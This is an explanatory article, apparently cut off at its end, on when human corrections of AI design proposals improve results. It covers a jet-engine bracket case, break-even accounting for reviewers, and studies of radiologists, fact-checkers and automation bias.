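# Human correction of AI proposals in design work: when it improves results and how to audit it

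## Proposals, corrections and outcomes in AI-assisted design

In AI-assisted design, a computer program proposes a solution to a design problem and a person decides whether to accept, change or reject it. The *proposal* may be the shape of a part, the settings of a machine, a forecast or a price. Often the program has already tested it in a *simulator*, a program that predicts how a design would perform and is used in place of a physical test. A *correction* is any change to the proposal or rejection of it by the person. Corrections can fix a bad design or spoil a good one, and an observer may not be able to tell which has happened.

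One example is a small metal bracket on the outside of a jet engine, which crews use to lift and move the engine. In 2013 General Electric and GrabCAD, an online community of engineers, invited the public to make a 2,033-gram bracket 30 percent lighter while keeping its stiffness and other mechanical properties (GE, 2013). They received nearly 700 designs, and the part has since become a common test case for design software. Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021), in *SimJEB*, cleaned up, simulated and published 381 of the designs.

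### From objective to physical test

Suppose an engineer now hands the job to a program. Somebody first has to state the objective, which in the contest was the lowest possible mass, and the constraints, which are limits that no design may break. The bracket had to fit inside a given space, keep its bolt holes where they were and suit 3D printing in metal. Under each of four specified loads, the highest stress anywhere in the part could not exceed the yield stress of the titanium alloy, the point at which the metal starts to deform permanently. In symbols, the program looks for the shape *x* that

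minimises *m*(*x*), subject to *σ*max(*x*) ≤ *σ*yield,

where *m* is the mass and *σ*max the highest stress over all points and all four loads.

The program then proposes a shape. In *Mesh2Shell Neural Operator for Inverse Shape Optimization* (2026), for instance, a program reshaped a bracket from a synthetic collection and cut its maximum displacement (the furthest that any point moves under load) by 37.4 percent. The program was only minimising displacement, so an engineer who wanted a lighter bracket would still have to check its mass and stress.

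The next step is simulation, which for a solid part usually means finite-element analysis. This method divides the shape into a mesh of small blocks, calculates how far each corner moves under a load, and derives the stresses from those movements. Whalen and colleagues used blocks about 2 millimetres across. They caution that displacements are fairly accurate even where a few blocks are badly shaped, but that stresses are more sensitive to mesh quality and sharp corners. The contest's pass mark was a stress, so the pass or fail result depended on the more sensitive measure.

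The engineer decides on a design from its shape and the predictions, before anyone builds it and tests whether it breaks. GE printed ten finalists and pulled on each with 8,000 to 9,500 pounds of force. One failed, and the other nine went on to a twisting test. In *And the winners are*, GrabCAD congratulated the winners on passing the load conditions in simulation and, separately, those who had passed "during the real thing". Uncertainty about whether a design will hold up is normal in engineering, and Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) point out in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* that it often persists until after costly testing or deployment.

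### Fast models, search and trade-offs

A full finite-element run can be too slow to repeat for thousands of shapes, so engineers train fast approximate models, called surrogate models, on finished simulations. A surrogate estimates the result for a new shape almost at once, but it can be wrong in ways that a headline accuracy figure doesn't show. Cao and Song (2026), in *The norm, not the labels*, trained several surrogates on solids with internal cavities. One network had the lowest displacement error of their three-dimensional models but one of the highest stress errors, 5.3 times that of another model. The usual measure of displacement error gives little weight to the stiff patterns of deformation that carry most of the strain, so a model can do well on it and still misjudge the stress. Cao and Song recommend running a check that takes little computation on each prediction and sending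 failures back to the full solver. The check catches only gross errors.

The bracket has the same problem. *ArGEnT* (2026) reports that its model beat two rivals on displacement but only matched them on stress, and suggests this is because stress has sharper local changes. Also, in one version of the bracket data, 98.2 percent of the test shapes appear in the training set under a different load, according to *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators* (2026). A good score on that test set is no evidence of accuracy on new shapes, which are what a design program produces.

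The program also needs a way to decide what to try next. *Bayesian optimisation* is a search method for problems where each trial is expensive, and Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, describe it as a loop. The program fits a model to the trials so far. For any untried design the model gives a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. A rule picks the next trial, the simulator or the laboratory returns a result, and the program refits the model. One common rule picks the design with the highest value of

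*μ*(*x*) + *βσ*(*x*),

where *μ* is the predicted score, *σ* the uncertainty, and *β* a number that sets how much the search favours the unknown. Take bracket A, with a predicted score of 80 and an uncertainty of 2, and bracket B, with 76 and 5. If *β* is 1, the rule picks A (82 against 81). If *β* is 2, it picks B (86 against 84). So the design on the engineer's screen may be one with a lower predicted score, there because a trial of it would yield more information. An engineer who rejects B as inferior may be right about B and still slow the search down.

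All this assumes a single score, but most design problems have several. Lighter brackets, for example, tend to bend more. Suppose one candidate weighs 400 grams and bends 0.5 millimetres, and another weighs 350 grams and bends 0.8. Each is better on one measure. A third, at 420 grams and 0.9 millimetres, is worse than both on both measures, so there is no reason to choose it. A design is *Pareto optimal* when no available alternative improves one objective without worsening another, and the set of all such designs is the Pareto front. Whalen and colleagues sorted the contest entries into six general types, from solid blocks to slender beams, and found at least one of each type on the front for mass and displacement. A simulator can't choose between two designs on the front, because the choice depends on how much extra bending is acceptable to save a gram. A person who picks a different design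 from the program's may simply weigh mass against bending differently.

### Where a person can step in

A person intervenes most visibly when they make the final decision to accept or reject a proposal. They can also change the objective (by ranking stiffness above saving the last 20 grams), the constraints (by requiring the bracket to clear a nearby pipe), the simulation inputs, or the candidate shape itself.

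The inputs to design software deserve more attention than they get. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked 20 mechanical designers to use a commercial design program to create a bracket for mounting a ship's engine. The designers entered the loads, the zones that had to stay free of material, and the permitted materials and manufacturing methods. The solver ran for about half an hour and returned some 20 designs to choose from. All five designers who worked without help set up the loads wrongly, and none of their final brackets passed the structural analysis. Choosing more carefully among the designs could not have helped them much, because the solver had optimised every one for the wrong forces.

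People intervene partly because they have *private information*, relevant knowledge that the system lacks. When asked how the bolt clearances would affect servicing, one designer in that experiment saw that a mechanic could not get a socket onto the bolts, and reserved more free space. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) lists manufacturability, scale-up, safety and regulation among considerations that are hard to write into an optimiser.

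Some workflows include an *approval gate*, where work stops until someone accepts or edits the proposal. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes a processor-design system in which an AI agent writes a component and tests it. If a test fails, the agent suggests a repair and waits for the engineer's approval. The engineer can also rewrite the code by hand, and the agent then tests the new version. Without this retest, which is easy to leave out of a design process, the human edit would be the only part of the design that nobody has checked.

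Corrections come in several kinds, which call for different names:

- An *override* rejects the proposal and puts another choice in its place. The engineer drops the program's bracket and uses last year's.
- An *adjustment* keeps the proposal but changes an amount or a part of it, say by thickening one arm by a millimetre.
- A *veto* rejects the proposal and puts nothing in its place, so the program has to try again or the work stops.
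- A *change to the objective* leaves the present candidate alone and alters what the program will propose from then on.
- A *transfer of control* settles who makes the next decisions.

*When AI Bends Metal* (Tarraf, Kassem-Manthey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for pressing sheet metal into parts. The system starts from an AI estimate of the machine settings and simulates the result. Either an expert or Bayesian optimisation then picks the next settings. Control can also shift gradually from the expert to the optimiser, as in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026), where the weight on the expert's preferences shrinks as trials accumulate.

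Programs can now run most of the design loop without human intervention. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, built a system that designed the floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. The design used 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1 percent less than a human-optimised baseline, and an automated reviewer decided when the search could stop. Human review came at the end, when a panel from the China Classification Society, which certifies marine structures, sent three rounds of queries. The design was refined before the society approved it in principle. Detailed design and fabrication inspection were still to come.

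### What "better" means, and compared with what

The contest rewarded a mix of stiffness and low weight, and the winning bracket weighed 327 grams, 84 percent less than the original. A company making the part would also care about safety, profit, the time until the part is ready, and *cost-to-target*, the total spent on trials before a design meets its specification. Tarraf and colleagues include energy, material, computing time and the expert's own involvement in the cost of a search. These measures can conflict. An engineer who thickens an arm of the bracket adds weight along with safety margin, and one who insists on three more simulations may get a better part but deliver it late. Anyone who claims that corrections improve results therefore has to specify which result, preferably before looking at the data.

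Whatever the measure, the effect of a correction is a difference between two outcomes:

effect = result with the correction − result of the untouched proposal.

The second term is the *counterfactual outcome*, the result that the choice not taken would have given. Say the program proposes a 400-gram bracket, the engineer adds a 60-gram rib, and the 460-gram version passes every test. The test record doesn't show whether the rib prevented a crack or added 60 grams for nothing, because it would be the same whether or not the 400-gram version would have passed.

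Design has an advantage here over many other kinds of decision. An engineer can keep the rejected version and simulate it too, whereas a judge who refuses bail never learns what the defendant would have done. (The comparison then inherits the simulator's errors, and few firms will pay to build a part they have turned down.)

In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and took over when they saw fit. The researchers scored each human action and the robot's own action with the same reference function, an estimate of how well the task would go from that point. The human action scored higher in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, so at least three in ten brought no gain by this measure.

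### Four cases

A proposal can be good or faulty, and a person can accept or correct it. The four combinations typically look like this for the bracket.

| | The engineer accepts | The engineer corrects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good proposal** | The light bracket goes ahead and holds. | The engineer adds metal that the part did not need: a *harmful correction*. |
| **Faulty proposal** | The bracket fails, though the engineer could have spotted the wrong load: a *missed correction*. | The engineer finds the wrong load and reruns the design, and the new bracket holds: a useful correction. |

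The right-hand column simplifies the outcomes. A correction is harmful whenever its result is worse than the unchanged proposal would have given, so a clumsy repair to a faulty bracket can be harmful too. A correction may also improve a proposal that was already good.

Gmeiner and colleagues saw changes go both ways in one experiment. A human operator, posing as an AI assistant, put questions to some of the designers while they worked. One designer had noticed weak spots in the generated brackets. Asked why the solver might have produced such shapes, this designer found that the forces were wrong, fixed them, and finished with a bracket that met all five of the researchers' criteria. Another had the loads right, began to doubt them when asked what would happen if they were wrong, and changed them for the worse. (Both were editing their own inputs and not a finished proposal, but the same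 thing can happen with either.)

The engineer does not know which row of the table applies. An engineer who accepts every proposal will never make a harmful correction but will miss every fault, while one who redoes everything has the opposite problem. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated proposal without enough checking, and it pushes people towards missed corrections. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's proposals even when it performs better than the person, and it pushes people towards harmful corrections. Counting how often engineers override the program is not enough to distinguish good judgement from either habit.

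### Who has watched designers do this

Few studies observe working designers correcting real AI proposals, and fewer measure how the corrections affect the results. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such observation through interviews with 12 professionals at an advertising company, whose designs must beat a benchmark on a score that an AI model predicts. The interviews cover trust, frustration and workarounds, but the study did not measure whether the designers' own judgement made the advertisements better or worse. Ogawa and colleagues also cite a survey of human-AI decision research, which found that experts seldom take part in such studies, even when the task calls for expertise.

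Other studies are less realistic in some respect. Gmeiner and colleagues used real software, but their designers were new to its AI feature and each condition had only five people. *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (2023) followed trained engineers and architects who were also still learning their tools. Nandy and colleagues' jet-engine bracket experiment did measure the quality of choices, but the adviser was simulated and most participants were students. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), in which engineers chose among AI-generated drones, found that the way a design is presented affects the choice, and described the earlier evidence on this question as insufficient.

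More evidence comes from other lines of work. Sales forecasters, price-setters, warehouse packers, loan officers and judges also receive recommendations and sometimes change them, and their organisations can hold records of thousands of these decisions and their outcomes. Researchers can use these records to test whether, and under what conditions, people tell good proposals from bad ones. But the records are a poor guide to how large the effect of correction would be in design. A sales forecast is a single number that can be checked within weeks, whereas someone designing a bracket has to balance several competing objectives, may face that exact problem only once, and must wait for physical tests to learn how well the design performs.

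## When a human correction should improve the result

Giving a person the final say over a program's proposals seems unable to make the result worse, because the person can accept good proposals and change bad ones. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, this duty starts in December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Whether people improve results by overriding the system is a separate question.

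The argument holds for an ideal decision-maker. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person who combines evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes will, on average, do at least as well with an AI's output as without it, and at least as well as the AI alone. For the argument to hold for anyone else, the person must know something the program doesn't, be able to tell when that knowledge matters, give it the right weight, and use few resources on the review.

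### How the argument can fail

The designer who noticed that a mechanic could not get a socket onto the bolts had information that the program lacked. An engineer who looks only at the stress plot that the program has already used adds no information, so the engineer's change helps only if they interpret the plot better than the program does.

People who have private information may not recognise when it is useful. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesises that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have private information. Suppose a program predicts a peak stress of 800 megapascals in a bracket and the engineer expects 900. An engineer who always weights the two equally will settle on 850, which is too low if the engineer knows of a vibration load that nobody entered, and probably too high if the 900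 was a hunch. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises Balakrishnan and colleagues as finding that people rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is worth more, and too little when it is worth less. Similarly, in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who received algorithmic advice on every case often failed to identify the cases in which it was most useful to them.

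An engineer can also pick the right case to correct but change the design by the wrong amount. Someone who discovers a missing load might thicken an arm by one millimetre, or by ten, when it needed three.

Review takes time even when the person accepts the proposal. That time grows quickly if each correction needs another run of the solver, as it should. A reviewer who agrees with the program on every case adds time without changing the result.

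### The break-even point

Simple accounting shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose that a share *q* of the program's proposals are good and the rest are faulty. The reviewer fixes a share *d* of the faulty ones and spoils a share *f* of the good ones. Each fix gains *G*, each spoiled proposal loses *L*, and each review costs *c*. Compared with accepting everything, the average gain per proposal is

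(1 − *q*)*dG* − *qfL* − *c*.

Suppose a reviewer fixes 60 percent of faulty proposals and spoils 10 percent of good ones, and that fixing one proposal does as much good as spoiling one does harm. If 70 of 100 proposals are good, the reviewer fixes 18 and spoils 7, which is a clear improvement. If 90 are good, the same reviewer fixes 6 and spoils 9, so the company would do better to accept every proposal unchanged.

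With *c* = 0 and *G* = *L*, review pays only if

*d*/*f* > *q*/(1 − *q*).

The ratio must exceed 2.3 when 70 percent of proposals are good, 9 when 90 percent are, and 99 when 99 percent are. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 6, which is high enough in the first case but not in the other two. Reviewers therefore need a higher ratio as the program improves, and someone whose corrections were useful can start doing harm after a software upgrade, even if they review just as well as before.

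Telling reviewers to be more vigilant may not help, because a more suspicious reviewer tends to change more good proposals as well as more faulty ones. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are good, and the reviewer now fixes 80 percent of the faulty ones but spoils 30 percent of the good ones. The reviewer then fixes 8 proposals and spoils 27.

A lower *d*/*f* is enough when a fault costs much more than a needless correction. If review is free, *d*/*f* has to exceed *q*/(1 − *q*) multiplied by *L*/*G*. Suppose a faulty bracket would drop a jet engine, at 50 times the cost of the metal and time wasted by a needless correction. At *q* = 0.9, the required ratio falls from 9 to 0.18. The reviewer who fixes 6 proposals in every hundred and spoils 9 now produces a net gain of 6 × 50 − 9 = 291 units, so review pays as long as it costs less than 2.9 units per proposal. A safety check can therefore make sense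 even if most of its interventions are unnecessary.

But this only works if needless corrections do little harm. An unneeded rib adds a few grams, but moving a bolt hole into a highly stressed area may cause the kind of failure the review was meant to prevent. In that case *L* is as large as *G*, and the threshold returns to 9.

Even when a low rate of successful repair would be enough to improve the result, correction doesn't help if the reviewer can't see the fault. In Gmeiner and colleagues' experiment, all five unaided designers entered the wrong loads. They had hardly any good proposals to spoil, so almost any rate of successful repair would have improved the result. But none of them ended up with a sound bracket, so *d* was zero.

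(The formula leaves out two kinds of correction, those that make a faulty proposal worse and those that make a good one better. Either could have a term of its own.)

### Weighting two estimates

Many corrections are adjustments to a number, and here the question is how far to move it. Suppose an AI and an engineer each estimate the load at which a bracket will start to deform. Neither is biased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, but the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1 kilonewton and the engineer's have one of 2. If the final estimate gives the engineer's figure a weight *w* and the AI's figure the rest, its mean squared error is

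*w*²*σ*H² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*A² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*A*σ*H,

where *σ*H and *σ*A are the standard deviations of the human and AI errors and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The weight that makes this as small as possible is

*w*\* = (*σ*A² − *ρσ*A*σ*H) / (*σ*A² + *σ*H² − 2*ρσ*A*σ*H).

If the errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), the best weight on the engineer is 0.2. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is zero.

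| Weight on the engineer | Mean squared error, independent errors | Mean squared error, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 (engineer alone) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

If the errors are independent, the less accurate engineer's estimate should still get a fifth of the weight, because the two sets of errors partly cancel. This reduces the mean squared error by 20 percent compared with using the AI alone. Giving the engineer a weight above 0.4, as an equal split does, makes the estimate worse than the AI's own.

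A model by Amin and colleagues helps explain why the best weight drops to zero. In it, the person and the AI each average pieces of evidence from a common pool. For its errors to be half as large as the engineer's, the AI must have four times as many pieces. If the AI also has all the engineer's pieces, the correlation between their errors is exactly 0.5. The engineer then has no private information, so any weight on the engineer's figure counts some of the evidence twice.

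Amin and colleagues then work out what happens when people make this mistake and treat the AI's output as independent of what they already know. If the person already has less than half of the AI's evidence, seeing the output always helps. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the person less accurate. In one illustration, the overlap is about two-thirds, and the AI-assisted person beats both the unassisted person and the AI alone only while the AI's precision (one divided by the variance of its errors) is between roughly 0.7 and 1.1 times the person's. That range is narrow, so an improving AI may not stay in it for long.

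When the human and the AI have separate evidence, combining it can be far more informative than using either part alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. If only one is consulted and gives a positive result, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both are consulted and both give a positive result, it is 83.1 percent.

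### Radiologists with an AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how professionals combine such evidence. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray, so the history was private information. Some radiologists judged the same patient with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each person's opinion changed.

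Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average distance from the panel's verdict by 4 percent, which is consistent with the case for human review. Seeing the AI's probabilities narrowed the gap between the radiologists' own probabilities and the AI's by 18.3 percent, but brought no average improvement. The radiologists did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worse when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

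To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked in log odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

belief with the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × belief without the AI.

The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own judgement nearly full weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent, and the AI's result, at full weight, multiplies the odds by nine. If the two sources are independent, the new probability should be 69 percent. With the estimated weights, it is 34 percent.

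Some answers got worse because radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, when both had drawn on the same image. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this, since a radiologist who made only that mistake would move in the right direction and stop too early, which is still an improvement. For example, say 10 percent of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance at 60 percent, while the AI's figure for the same image is 30 percent. Because 30 is above the base rate of 10, the radiologist takes it as further evidence for the abnormality and goes higher than 60. But the AI's figure already takes the shadow into account and is much lower than the radiologist's, so it may well be better to lower the estimate.

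The data fit this account. When the AI's figure was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists' probabilities rose on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that overlooking the shared evidence would push the radiologist the wrong way in 22.5 percent of assessments, and seeing the AI's figure did make those answers worse. They expected an improvement in another 25.1 percent and found a large one. In the remaining half, the effect could have gone either way, and the answers got slightly worse.

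The researchers then looked for the best way to divide cases between the AI and radiologists. They found that most cases should go to one or the other alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The division depends on how much a mistake costs, compared with a radiologist's time, which they priced at $10 per patient. For one common abnormality, the AI should handle almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs enough, radiologists should handle about half, mostly without the AI's prediction. Even if radiologists were ideal reviewers and a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, 21 percent of cases would still go to the AI alone, because the radiologists would only agree with it and their review would be wasted.

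These are averages, and 48 percent of the radiologists did improve with the AI. All of them had seen 50 examples of its output beforehand, but the experiment can't show what months of use with feedback would do.

### When to automate and when to assist

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to decide which cases a person should handle in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. It needs one curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an AI's estimate *x* of the chance that it is true. The estimates must be calibrated, so that, for example, 80 percent of the statements rated at 80 percent are true. Someone who always follows the AI is then right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. A rational person would never be less accurate than that, so automation would never improve accuracy.

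In an online experiment, 1,501 participants each checked 30 factual statements using estimates from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, of how likely each statement was to be true. When the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, participants would have done better to follow it. Between those values, they were more accurate than the AI. When the estimate was 50 percent, which gave them no help, they were right 62 percent of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work between people and the AI.

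| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| Person, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a person without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a person with its estimate | 74.9% |

People did better with the AI's help, but when they had the final say on every statement, they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Results were best when the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest. Under that arrangement, showing people the AI's estimates for their cases made no detectable difference.

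The participants' main problem was overconfidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their use of the AI's estimate would have added only 0.1. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on accuracy. The radiologists, by contrast, weighed their own evidence about right but gave too little weight to the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. If so, engineers may need a different remedy from the public.

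In an August 2026 revision, the researchers used the same curve to predict results with a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. On a sample of 5,000 statements, they had estimated accuracy with GPT-4o at 74.1 percent when people had the final say and 73.3 percent for the AI alone. With the newer model, they predict 83.0 percent when people have the final say and 86.4 percent for the AI alone. The estimated effect of giving people the final say changes from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 3.4, although people behave exactly as before, because the break-even ratio rises from 2.7 to 6.4 between those two levels of AI accuracy. Under the best division of work, the share of statements given to people falls from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and with the newer model they raise accuracy only from 86.4 to 86.7 percent.

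Nobody has run this last comparison with real participants. It assumes that an estimate of, say, 80 percent has the same effect on people whichever model produced it. However, predictions from the curve came within 1.6 points of the actual results in the second experiment.

### From yes-or-no questions to design

Both experiments used questions with two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer was enough to identify the right one. An engineer who rejects a bad bracket still has to come up with a better one, so spotting faults is only part of what *d* measures. But the engineer might also produce a better design than any the program would have found, which has no equivalent in fact-checking.

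Design problems also tend to have several acceptable answers, and the program may help more by narrowing the choice than by making it. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver choosing among three routes. Without help, the driver picks the best route 90 percent of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best. A navigation app then offers only the best and the worst. That is a poor shortlist by the driver's own ranking, but the driver never confuses those two routes and so always picks the best. An engineer might likewise choose better between two very different brackets than between two similar ones. The result is theoretical, and it depends on the best option being on the list.

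Some evidence suggests that people add more when the question is open-ended. According to Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, combining human expertise with AI models gave the most accurate open-ended diagnoses, because people and AI make different mistakes. This is consistent with independent errors partly cancelling when opinions are pooled. But the result supports pooling human and AI opinions, and a single doctor who can overrule the AI may not weight them as well. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether their radiology result applies to generative AI.

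Simulating each design correction before anyone relies on it should lower *f*, the share of good proposals that people spoil. This works less well for corrections that rest on private information. When a designer makes room for a mechanic's socket wrench, a stress simulation will show any extra weight or lost stiffness but not the easier servicing, so a good correction can look like a bad one.

The policy of automating confident cases is harder to apply to design work because it depends on calibrated probabilities, and calibration requires a large set of similar cases with known outcomes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had about 42,000 labelled statements. A company that designs a few dozen brackets a year, and physically tests only some of them, has no comparable data. Its design program may attach an uncertainty to each prediction, but the model that estimates it was trained on earlier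 shapes, and the search is likely to lead to shapes unlike them.

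## Automation bias and the opposite error

The break-even formula takes a reviewer's rates of fixing and spoiling proposals as given, but both rates depend on how the reviewer reacts to seeing a program's answer. Reviewers may accept faulty proposals they could have caught or reject good ones, and often the same person makes both errors.

Automation bias leads people to check automated output too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they also discount information that contradicts it. This leads to two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong proposal. For example, the program recommends thinning one arm of a bracket, and the engineer does so despite having a test report showing that such arms crack. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, the software marks overstressed regions in red, and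 because nothing is red, the engineer never notices that a bolt hole is too close to an edge.

Omissions are harder to study because there is no bad advice on record for anyone to have followed. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied them by removing one important step from ChatGPT's advice. They asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and offered them the altered advice. The missing step appeared in 15 percent of the plans by people who took the advice and 30 percent of the plans by people who declined it. Participants chose whether to ask for advice, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Plans written with the advice still covered more of the steps in a model answer, 55 percent compared with 27 percent for the others. An aid can evidently make work more complete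 overall while making a particular omission more likely to remain.

*Complacency* is a related problem of attention, in which a person monitors the system less closely than its reliability warrants. This causes no errors as long as the program is right, but it often leads to errors of omission when the program is wrong. Automation bias can occur without complacency, as when an engineer studies every stress plot and still sides with the program against better evidence.

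*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first number one sees, whether or not it came from a machine. Researchers usually measure the pull of a number by the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If an engineer first estimates a bracket's failure load at 10 kilonewtons, then sees the program's figure of 14 and settles on 11, the estimate has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. A high weight can be right. In the earlier example, the best weight on the AI was 0.8 because its errors were half the size of the engineer's and independent of them.

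People can also follow a program because it is usually right and they have no good reason to doubt it in this case. This trust is justified, but it will sometimes lead to wrong decisions too.

### What would prove bias

A single acceptance of a wrong proposal is very weak evidence of automation bias. Suppose an engineer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time and a program 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. In 100 cases they will disagree about 23 times, and the program will be right in 19 of those. If the engineer can't tell which 19, the best policy is to accept the program's answer every time. In the other 4 cases, the engineer will then give up a right answer for a wrong one, which looks exactly like automation bias.

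A convincing test needs to establish what the person would have decided without the proposal. It also needs proposals that the researchers know to be wrong, and evidence within the person's reach that contradicts them. Then the researchers have to compare the person's behaviour with that of a sensible user who knows the system's record. (Planting known faults in real work is one way to get the wrong proposals.)

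In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7 percent), the expert moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong one when the AI's estimate was wrong, and in 29 the expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one when the AI's estimate was correct. The experts' average error still fell with the AI's estimates, from about 14 percentage points to 12.

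The 7 percent is hard to interpret. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and this error could not occur, so the rate when the AI was wrong was higher. But no group did the task twice without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency in judging a difficult image a second time.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.48 with a ten-second countdown and 0.41 without one. The 38 harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth. The experts also shifted towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less strongly. That shift is better evidence of a bias than the size of the weight.

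Some experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but the radiologists also had the images and the training to read them.

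In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a similar test with a chatbot and added a group that had no AI. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. People without the chatbot got 45.8 percent right. Those with access got 71.0 percent right on puzzles where it was correct and 31.5 percent where it was wrong. The wrong answers were assigned to puzzles at random, so the chatbot caused the drop from 45.8 to 31.5 percent. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8 percent of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100.

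Anyone willing to work through the puzzle could have caught the error, so this comes close to automation bias in the strict sense. But the participants didn't know that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time, and someone whose everyday chatbot solves such puzzles correctly had good reason to trust this one. Averaged over both kinds of question, people with access to the chatbot still did slightly better than those without, at about 51 percent.

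Effects like these may be weaker in the workplace. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but we would expect the same result if they had ignored it.

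### Why people stop checking

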